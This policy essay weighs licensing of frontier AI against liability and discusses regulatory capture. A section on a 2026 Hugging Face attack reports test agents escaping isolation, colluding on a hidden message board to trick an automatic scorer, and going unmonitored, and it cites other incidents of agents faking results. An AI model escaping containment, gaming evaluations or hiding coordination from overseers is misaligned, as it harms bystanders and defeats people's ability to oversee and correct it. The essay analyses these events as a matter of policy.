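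All pending bills, including the Sanders–Casar bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, lapse when the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and, by the count of Lau and colleagues, at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so a Democratic bill would need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is probably achievable. However, President Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win that many without weakening the rules until they do little.

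California may act sooner. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, place every major AI company under continuing independent evaluation, and limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these proposals go to a legislature returning on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably block the requirement for independent evaluators, while Trahan's revision would let it stand if it were stricter than the federal rule.

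## The argument for approval before release, including for hazards nobody has listed

Hawley asked Altman in 2023 why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. A licence is worth its delay and expense only where the threat of a lawsuit would not make a developer careful enough. Supporters of licensing think that threat would not make developers careful enough to prevent a catastrophe. They also argue that, because frontier models could cause one in ways nobody foresees, an authority should examine each model before its public release, though this conclusion is the hardest part of their case to defend.

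### When the threat of a lawsuit falls short

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation, which sets required precautions in advance, as ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Shavell names four considerations that decide between them: who knows more about the danger, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether that party would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

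For an AI catastrophe, the developer's ability to pay probably matters most. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $10 billion in expected damage, so the developer ought to buy it. But a company worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, however large the judgment against it. The safeguard is worth only $2 billion to its shareholders, so they would rather go without it. This difference between the safeguard's value to shareholders and to society disappears when a disaster is small enough for the developer to pay for all the damage. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, and a developer in the bill's top tier could probably pay that much.

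Victims may also have trouble bringing a case. If a terrorist used a model's advice, the victims would have to prove that the advice made a difference and that the developer should have prevented it. With an open-weight model, the copy used might have changed hands and been retrained several times. After the most extreme disasters, there might be no working court to hear the claim.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is usually a reason to prefer liability to approval before release, but it is a weaker reason when a danger would surprise the developer too. A developer usually knows its model and its own shortcuts better than any official does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge, whereas an official who knows less may require the wrong precautions. The developer has less of an advantage with dangers it doesn't foresee, and an authority that collects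 incident reports from every company may notice something that no single company could.

Liability is also cheaper to run than approval before release, because courts act only when someone sues, while an authority has to examine the safe models as well as the dangerous ones. This advantage matters less when there are only a few developers to examine.

Prior rules and lawsuits can also work together. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that neither reduces risk by the right amount alone, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape paying, and that using both is generally better. The framework Hawley published with Blumenthal similarly combined a licence with a right to sue.

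The case for acting before harm occurs does not by itself justify a licence, because a supervisor can also do that by fining developers who skip precautions. The fine does not have to match the size of a possible disaster. It only has to exceed what the company saved by skipping the precaution, by enough to make up for the chance that nobody notices. A licence does more than a fine where one mistake is irreversible, because a fine for an unsafe release comes after the model is out.

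### Why frontier models might need a check in advance

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to think that frontier models are a case of this kind.

One difficulty is the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Researchers have seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, though others dispute how real the jumps are. A general-purpose model also has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Users discover more capabilities after release by retraining the model on their own data, connecting it to tools such as a search engine, or asking in a better way. Simply telling a language model to reason step by step, for example, substantially improved its answers. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user discovered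 a nonsense word that made it malfunction.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Many harmful requests also look like harmless ones, since a propagandist and a marketing department both need copywriting. Unexpected capabilities make the problem worse, because developers do not know which requests to train a model to refuse if they do not know what it can do.

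The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost very little, so far more people could misuse a model than build one. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical.

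If all three problems occur together, a model is released with a danger nobody knows about, its safeguards do not cover that danger, and by the time anyone notices, the copies cannot be recalled. That is a good reason to examine models before release, especially open-weight models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still retrain it or switch it off, so mistakes are easier to correct.

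The paper's recommendation is more cautious than its account of the problem. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they think requiring a licence for the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also want governments to develop safety standards and hire experts first. For a narrow program built to design toxic molecules, they prefer a targeted rule, because its danger is predictable.

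They also quote Amodei's remark that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people are using it. If he was right, government examiners with a few months and a laboratory would not discover those abilities either, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on an examination before release.

### How much a general gate would catch

One argument for requiring approval before release is that some models will have a serious flaw of a kind that no safety rule names, and safeguards written for specific hazards would let those models through. If an authority has to examine every model above a threshold, and may refuse approval on any serious ground, its examiners will find some of those flaws before release. Licensing would still not catch dangers nobody has thought of, since somebody has to think of a danger before refusing a licence over it.

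The examiners must find the flaw and have the legal power to act on it. The 2024 Senate framework, which covered only four listed dangers, would not have given them that power.

An invented example shows how much depends on finding the flaw. Say that 60% of serious flaws belong to hazards on the official list, and that targeted tests catch 80% of those. The tests then catch 48% of all serious flaws. A general gate runs the same tests and adds an open-ended examination, in which experts look for anything wrong. If *d* is the share of unlisted flaws that this examination finds, then

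share of serious flaws caught = 0.48 + 0.4 × *d*

If the examination finds 10% of unlisted flaws, the gate adds 4 percentage points, for a total of 52%, and if it finds half, the gate adds 20 points, for a total of 68%. If it finds none, the gate only delays release.

The authority could instead spend the money on better targeted tests. Raising their success rate from 80% to 90% would increase the share of all serious flaws caught by 6 percentage points, so the open-ended examination would have to find at least 15% of unlisted flaws to do as well. The examination would also delay some sound models by mistake. Suppose that five of 100 models have a serious flaw, that two of those five have an unlisted one, and that the examiners wrongly hold back 5% of the 95 sound models. They would delay about 24 sound models for every unlisted flaw they caught if they found 10% of such flaws, and about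 five if they found half.

Unlisted flaws may do more damage than listed ones because nobody has prepared for them, in which case 4 points could be worth more than they appear. But officials can add hazards to a list as they discover them. Stanford HAI recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about new risks without a huge increase in staff. Adding hazards as they turn up works well if the first accident of each kind is small enough to learn from.

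The argument for a general gate depends heavily on *d*. Anderljung and colleagues do not estimate it, and they wrote in 2023 that the field still lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests even for known dangers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine approval regulation, which they define as licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments. Carpenter (2024), summarising the paper, says such a system fits frontier AI badly partly because the harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities. The figures above therefore help show what the argument requires, but not whether it succeeds.

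### Could a licence work in practice?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, object that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. A government could watch data centres for large training runs, but the runs needed for any given capability keep getting smaller. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that Falcon, one of the best open language models in mid-2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They therefore write that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time", and only with extraordinary powers of surveillance.

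If language models followed the same curve as image classifiers, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $23 million in seven years, which a great many organisations could afford. Defenders could still use a delay of a few years to repair vulnerable software or to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the affected company has fixed it. But defenders can only prepare for dangers they know about, so the delay is worth much less for an unlisted hazard unless the examiners find it.

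Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry and so increase risk, because a security flaw in one dominant model would expose every product built on it. This is in slight tension with their first objection, since a rule that is easy to evade should not keep many competitors out. Both objections can be right if honest companies obey the rule and criminals do not. In that case, licensing would do little about criminals who build their own models, but it could still prevent accidents at honest companies.

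Guha and colleagues doubt that an authority could design the test for approval. Engineers can design a crash test because they know how people use cars and how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the authority does not know which conditions to reproduce. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change how a model behaves. Requiring a new application for every update would leave known faults in place while the developer waits, but if hardly any updates required one, the approved version would no longer be the one people use.

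Guha and colleagues also expect small models to keep catching up with large ones, which would either let dangerous models fall below a computing threshold or give the authority more applications than it can handle. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* makes a related criticism of Altman's plan, that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it covers only efforts above a certain scale.

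They also wonder whether the model is the right thing to control. In 2010 Congress held a hearing on synthetic biology amid fears that amateurs would build pathogens, and those fears did not come true. Guha and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia and found that both gave similar pointers towards making a pandemic virus. The comparison used an early chatbot, so it is poor evidence about the models of 2026. But a rule on laboratories and their suppliers works wherever the attacker got the instructions, including from an unlicensed model, though it protects only against the dangers it covers.

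Supporters have three replies.

**Revocable licences.** An authority that can withdraw or narrow a licence can approve a model on the evidence it has, then revise that decision if users report problems. In the United States, revocation raises a question of due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before taking someone's property. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. For instance, a statute might limit each licence to one year, with no right to renewal. Revocation still does little about open-weight models.

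The authority could approve a release in stages, allowing a small one first and a larger one later, much as Marcus suggested to the senators. This answers Amodei's remark, because real users would do part of the examining. Suppose a flaw appears once in every million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 customers hold 100 conversations each, the chance is about 63%. For the trial to work, someone still has to recognise the flaw, and the harm has to be small enough to bear. A trial could also miss a flaw that appears only when a skilled attacker works at it for weeks.

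Guha and colleagues describe two existing regulatory tools that would help. One is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product, which financial regulators have used. The other, which the Food and Drug Administration has begun to explore for medical devices, lets a manufacturer agree in advance which updates it may make without applying again. They caution that an approach suited to narrow medical software may not suit frontier models.

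**Duties that do not depend on prediction.** *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives examples of broad requirements for frontier developers, such as assessing risks and putting safety and security measures in place. Without knowing which danger will appear, a developer can guard its weights, monitor its models, report incidents and keep the ability to shut a model down. In the invented example, these duties would reduce the damage from flaws that examiners miss, without raising the share they catch.

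This is the best of the replies, but it also weakens the case for a licence, because a supervisor could enforce the same duties through inspections and fines. The licence adds a check that the precautions exist before release. How much this check matters depends on how often developers leave gaps that an outsider would notice in advance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models were supposed to work on isolated computers, but they got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

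OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

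The case illustrates Shavell's point about harm that leads to no lawsuit. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible for the attack. It told Hugging Face and went public the next day. A company with worse records, or one less willing to admit responsibility, might have left the victim with nobody to sue.

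A licence for release would not have covered the attack, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model that was never going on sale. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Such a licence might even have increased the risk. An authority that decides on releases needs to know what a model can do, so it would want more tests of this kind. If the law regulated only release, developers would run more of these dangerous tests without supervision.

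A licence for training would probably not have stopped the project at the start. The authority would have had little reason to refuse an established developer's plan for a model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The useful evidence came during training, when an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May and one reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed this sort of behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A licence that required the company to report such behaviour and allowed the authority to suspend the run would have offered a real chance to intervene.

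But a report depends on someone at the company understanding what the staff have seen. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or what their communication meant. The security team's repairs happened to wipe the board, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A legal duty to report might have made staff take the warnings more seriously, but it could not have guaranteed that.

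**A licence for internal use** looks more promising, because the authority could have set conditions for the tests. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on many training runs but not on these tests. An examiner who asked which activities the monitoring covered would have found the gap without having to imagine agents forming a swarm. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

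That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the hindsight of the investigation, so the result is probably better than an ordinary monitor would have achieved in July. The outside investigators did not check the result, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. An alert also helps only if someone then stops the test. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and a licence could require a similar rule.

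Other conditions might have achieved less. An inspector who checked the isolated computers would probably have passed them, since OpenAI had tested them and the agents escaped through flaws that were not publicly known. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. But testers relax such protections to learn what a model can do without them, so an authority could sensibly require isolation and monitoring during a test but not every safeguard used for the public. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

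It is hard to say whether this attack was a listed hazard. Cyberattack appears on almost every list, and the FRONTIER Act specifically mentions attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI was already testing for cyber capability when the attack occurred, but the test scored the agents on breaking into software, not on whether separate agents would find one another, share discoveries and attack a bystander. This was an unfamiliar route to a familiar hazard. A list that includes something as broad as loss of control would cover such routes on paper, and would come close to a general gate, but examiners would still need to find the routes.

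The attack was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Regulators can use such incidents to add hazards to their lists before anything worse happens, but one of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

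Timing also matters for rules that fall short of a licence. The FRONTIER Act covers internal models, and its verifiers would report at least every six months. Two months passed between the first message on 12 May and the height of the attack, so all of it could have happened between two reports.

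## The economic theory of regulatory capture applied to AI licences

A licensing authority protects the public only if it uses its powers for that purpose, and Hawley doubted in 2023 that it would. Economists have several explanations of how an industry comes to control its regulator. Some imply that licensing AI developers would be worse than not licensing them, while others imply only that it would cost more than necessary.

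### Why an industry might want to be licensed

The best-known explanation of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But the refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

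Two of his examples were licensing systems. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers in operation fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew immensely.

Stigler argues that voters tolerate regulation that protects incumbents because opposing it isn't worth their time. Suppose an AI licence keeps out competitors, earns each of four incumbents an extra $500 million a year, and costs 100 million users $30 a year each. Users lose $3 billion a year in total, while the companies gain $2 billion. But few users would study licensing rules to save $30, while each company could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still keep most of its gain. Elections don't correct the imbalance, because a voter chooses a representative for hundreds of issues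 at once.

The AI market does not fit this account perfectly, because many buyers of frontier models are large businesses that would notice a price rise and can afford lobbyists. Stigler thought that organised customers make licensing harder to obtain. For example, veterinarians, who sell to livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population.

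His evidence was also thin. He tried to use the size of an occupation and the share of its members in big cities to predict when each state began licensing it, but more than half of his estimates for the 11 occupations were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket adds that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the 1970s and early 1980s, although industries strong enough to win control of entry should have been able to keep it.

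### Why capture is usually partial

Stigler's theory also had trouble with rules that plainly hurt producers. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric utilities that had to charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one next door to it. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained such rules by giving the regulator something to lose. In his model, a regulator who sets prices wants as much political support as possible. Producers give more support when their profits rise, and consumers give less when prices rise. The regulator therefore raises the price until

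support gained per dollar of profit × profit gained per dollar of price = support lost per dollar of price

At the price a monopolist would choose, a small increase adds nothing to profit but still angers customers. A regulator who cares about support will therefore set a lower price, which gives producers some of what they want and leaves consumers some protection.

An AI authority would rule on licence applications instead of setting prices, but it would face a similar trade-off. Rejecting a promising newcomer would please the incumbents and annoy the newcomer's investors, its potential customers and probably the senators from its home state. Approving a dangerous model from an incumbent could lead to a disaster for which voters blame the authority.

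In Peltzman's model, a regulator can also favour one part of an industry over another. Stigler had already noticed this in the oil import quotas, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Small companies have votes and sympathetic legislators. The exemptions for small developers in the AI bills may therefore reflect politics as much as concern for competition, and they cast doubt on the idea that capture always favours the largest firm.

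Peltzman expected regulation to favour producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom. An AI licence might therefore start out fairly open to newcomers and become harder to get once revenues fall and incumbents want protection. His model is less clear about whether AI would attract this kind of regulation at all. Politicians gain less by regulating an industry with a few competing firms, where prices already lie between the competitive and the monopoly level, and frontier AI looks like such an industry. But he also observed that new regulation often arrives in fast-growing industries.

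### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows why a dominant firm might welcome a rule that costs it money, a case that neither Stigler nor Peltzman dwells on. If the rule costs smaller rivals more, they cut their output, the market price rises, and the dominant firm may gain more from the higher price than it spends on compliance. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can work even if no rival goes out of business. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage contract, which raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

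In their model, if the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by

*c* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *s*))

Here *c* is the amount the rule adds to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and *m* is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities *e* and *s* measure how strongly customers' purchases and the rivals' output, respectively, respond to price. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

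Suppose a firm has 60% of the market, the elasticity of demand (*e*) is 1 and the elasticity of its rivals' supply (*s*) is 2. A rule that adds $4 a unit to the rivals' costs and $1 a unit to the firm's own costs raises the price by about $1.78, so the firm gains about 78 cents on each unit it sells. If demand is three times as elastic, the price rises by only about 84 cents and the firm loses about 16 cents a unit.

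A leading AI developer would profit from a licensing requirement only if its customers had no unlicensed alternative, such as a cheap open-weight model. Otherwise, it would pay for compliance and also lose sales. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators to exempt open-source models below a capability threshold. That exemption would have undermined a strategy of using licences to limit competition, unless he thought those models were too weak to compete.

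### A worked example of compliance and delay

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the older theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with a company's output. Much of the cost of an AI licence would be fixed. A developer has to test its model, secure the weights and prepare the application however few customers it has. A fixed cost gives an existing rival no reason to change its output, but it can determine whether a company enters the market or stays in it.

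If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.125% of it on compliance. A company with $200 million in revenue would spend 25%, a larger share than most businesses keep as profit.

Lawmakers could exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The $200 million company would then pay nothing, but a company that reached $500 million would have to pay $50 million in compliance costs, or 10% of its revenue. If it makes a 20% profit before compliance, crossing the threshold would cut its profit from $100 million to $50 million, and it would have to grow to $750 million in revenue to make $100 million again. Some companies would stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to an incumbent instead of crossing it.

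Measuring the fixed cost against revenue can exaggerate the burden. A start-up that trains frontier models is funded by investors and may spend $1 billion a year while selling very little. A $50 million cost would be an unwelcome 5% of its budget, but probably wouldn't determine whether it survives. The fixed cost is hardest on companies of modest size that are not near the frontier, and a well-drawn threshold can exempt them.

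Delay is harder to fix. If the authority takes three months to review a model, a newcomer that has nothing else to sell and spends $100 million a month on staff and computing will spend $300 million while it waits, as much as six years of compliance would cost it. The incumbent also has to wait, but it keeps selling its old models and takes in $10 billion over the same three months. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, the incumbent loses $500 million. That is more than the newcomer loses, but it is only 1.25% of the incumbent's annual revenue, whereas the newcomer has to raise its $300 million from investors who don't yet know whether the authority will approve the model. Competitors may also release something better before the review is finished.

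An exemption for low-revenue developers would spare a newcomer the wait for a licence only if it included frontier models, and then some of the models that the law is meant to cover would go unexamined. If the law covers every frontier model, any newcomer that reaches the frontier has to wait, however small it is, and the wait matters more when the technology is moving faster.

The example also shows why an incumbent might oppose a licence. Each delay would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, which it would recover only if the licence kept out competitors that would otherwise have taken business from it.

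### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such a rule finds enough support to pass. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, he expected companies to fight the expensive ones, but some were afraid that economists like him would get rid of the rules. He compared this with the laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut.

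Yandle also thought that regulators try to limit their costs, including the consequences of their own mistakes. They therefore like simple rules that treat everybody alike, which can suit established companies too. Examples include a computing threshold and a requirement that every developer run the same tests.

In *AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers stand to profit from regulation. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He expected the bootleggers to get a government-protected cartel and the Baptists to be left wondering what had happened to their cause. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he wanted large companies and start-ups alike to build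 AI without government interference, and open-source AI to spread freely. He repeated the comparison in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered in July.

The charge of self-interest applies to Andreessen as well. His firm invests in start-ups, which would have to pay for licences, so he has a financial reason to oppose licensing, and Altman may have one to support it. Neither man's motive settles whether frontier models are dangerous, just as bootleggers' gains from closed bars don't settle whether drinking does harm.

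Yandle's theory is more useful for judging the details of a rule. The Baptists would accept any rule that reduced drinking, including a high tax on all liquor, but the bootleggers need one that closes the legal bars and leaves their own trade alone. For AI, provisions that make entry harder without making models safer, such as a minimum number of years in business, would be suspicious.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a different objection in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that licensing would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the strongest models. Their staff would have full use of a model, including its weights, while everyone else would get only the restricted version the companies chose to sell. This advantage would grow as AI became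 more capable, and it would increasingly attract people who want power for its own sake.

Howard's objection would hold even if the executives were sincere and the regulator incorruptible, so rules about lobbying and conflicts of interest do not answer it. It is strongest if supporters of licensing are right that frontier models will be extraordinarily powerful. If models turn out to be ordinary software, a licence would create an irritating oligopoly but would hardly threaten free society.

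Power may concentrate even without a licence, because training is expensive and most developers of the leading models keep the weights to themselves. Howard's argument is therefore strongest against rules that would stop companies from publishing weights they want to publish. Allowing publication spreads power more widely, including to criminals, and he and Anderljung's group disagree mainly about whether that is more dangerous than concentrating it.

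### Dependence on the industry's experts

A regulator can also come to favour an industry without any lobbying, because it relies on the industry for knowledge. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work at frontier developers, used to work there, or could double their pay by going there.

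The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a mild example of the problem, because the outside experts had to agree with OpenAI to leave its safeguards out of their assessment. An authority with a legal right to inspect wouldn't have to accept such terms. But if its staff learned everything they knew about safety from two or three incumbents, they might treat those companies' methods as the definition of safety and reject a newcomer that had found a cheaper way to get the same result.

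Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recount the most famous early prediction of this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would be inclined to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what one interested lawyer expected.

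### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss, who both teach at Harvard, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To show that this has happened, an investigator has to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that other people could dispute;
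- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to cause the move, and did enough to have plausibly caused a real part of it.

Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation doesn't prove capture, because every regulation makes somebody richer. An example in Carpenter and Moss's book closely resembles the AI debate. After large American textile firms had paid to meet a federal limit on cotton dust, which harms workers' lungs, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might have lasted because of inertia, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public liked it.

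By this standard, an incumbent's support for licensing proves little. Altman's testimony in May 2023 was an action by the industry, but he might have believed what he said, or expected regulation anyway and hoped for a version he found acceptable. Neither would show an intent to harm the public. Congress had also passed no licensing law, so there was no policy for the industry to have shifted. The public interest is hard to define too. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that investigators could look for it in the statutes Congress has passed, but that only works once there is a statute.

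Stronger evidence of capture might be a series of drafts in which a provision that helps newcomers disappears after a company lobbies against it, together with internal documents that show why the company wanted it removed. The specific requests AI companies have made, in public and in private, are therefore better evidence than the fact that some of them favour a licence.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard may miss real cases, and they doubt whether even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the example that comes closest, fully meets it. This is a drawback for legislators, who have to decide whether to create a licensing authority before there can be any proof that companies have captured it. Lack of proof is a fair answer to the claim that companies have already captured AI policy, but it doesn't answer the prediction that they will capture an authority Congress has yet to create.

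The degree of capture matters more than whether any occurs. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace it. Suppose a licence prevents $10 billion a year in expected harm. Capture that costs the public $4 billion a year in higher prices and lost innovation would be weak, and the licence would still be worth having, but capture that costs $12 billion would be strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the mostly American agencies their contributors studied were far from completely captured.

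An industry can also capture an authority by making it lenient. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a Wall Street Journal columnist called the agency that oversaw offshore drilling a rubber stamp for BP. A captured AI authority might approve incumbents' models too readily and delay everyone else's. This would complicate reform, because quicker approval would help newcomers but also make it easier for an incumbent to get a dangerous model approved.

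### Designing a licence to resist capture

The simplest fix in the compliance example is to phase in the cost. A company could pay 10% of its revenue above $500 million until it reached the full $50 million at $1 billion, with taxpayers covering the rest. No company would then lose money by growing past the threshold, but taxpayers would bear an added expense and newcomers would still have to wait for approval.

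A deadline for decisions would limit the wait, but the law has to set out what happens if the authority misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, a company can get approval by submitting more material than the examiners can review in time. If it isn't, the deadline has little force. The authority could instead review newcomers' applications first, though it would need a way to spot an incumbent applying through a subsidiary.

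Stigler told reformers that preaching to regulators is useless and that regulators behave differently only when their political support changes. A licensing law could therefore fund an advocate to represent users in the authority's proceedings, as some American states do when utilities ask to raise their rates. It could also give start-ups and business customers a right to object to new licence conditions. They would be a useful check on rules that protect incumbents, but not on leniency, since most of them would like approval to be cheap and quick.

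To depend less on the industry's experts, the authority could run its own tests, pay salaries close to the industry's, and bar its staff from joining a licensed developer for some years after they leave. Good engineers may refuse a job that restricts where they can work next, though, and the bar wouldn't affect officials who share the industry's outlook but don't plan to work there. Cutting off contact with the industry would go too far, because the authority also needs the information companies provide. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a formal model in which an industry supplies more information when it has a chance to influence the regulator, so making the regulator immune to influence isn't generally the best policy. The authority could also publish what each company submits, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that outsiders can check it.

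The law could also require the authority to give written reasons for each refusal and to accept any method that achieves the required level of safety, so that newcomers need not copy the incumbents' methods. Courts could then overturn unreasonable decisions. But judges know less about AI than the examiners do, and a two-year appeal is little use to a start-up with one year of funding.

Congress could set the whole licensing system to expire unless it votes for renewal, as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would after seven years. Yandle warned that reform is difficult when a rule is the product of a hard-won political bargain, and an expiry date would at least make Congress reconsider the rule. But it would also give incumbents an occasion to lobby for better terms, and a deadlocked Congress could let a useful licence lapse by accident.

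None of these measures addresses Howard's objection. To address it, the law could require licensed developers to give outside researchers deep access to their models and to sell to competitors on the same terms as to other customers. The public would learn more about what the models can do, but the companies would still hold the weights and decide how to use them.

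## What happened in four licensed industries

Theory alone can't settle whether an AI licensing authority would protect the public or the companies it licenses. Both sides of the debate draw on the United States' decades of experience licensing airlines, medicines, nuclear reactors and aircraft designs. Airline licensing was economic, because regulators used it to decide who could compete. The other three are safety licences, which are closer to what supporters of AI licensing want.

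| Industry | What needed approval | Entry | Safety | Evidence of capture | What changed the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Each new airline, route and fare | No new airline on the main routes | Separate safety rules, steady improvement | Strong on entry | Reformers inside the agency, then Congress |
| Drugs | Each new drug | Open to companies that can afford the trials | Kept thalidomide off the US market | Weak | A disaster, patients' protests, industry fees |
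| Nuclear power | Building and running each reactor | Almost no new reactors ordered after the mid-1970s | One serious accident, no clearly proven deaths | A conflict of duties more than capture | The 1974 split of the agency |
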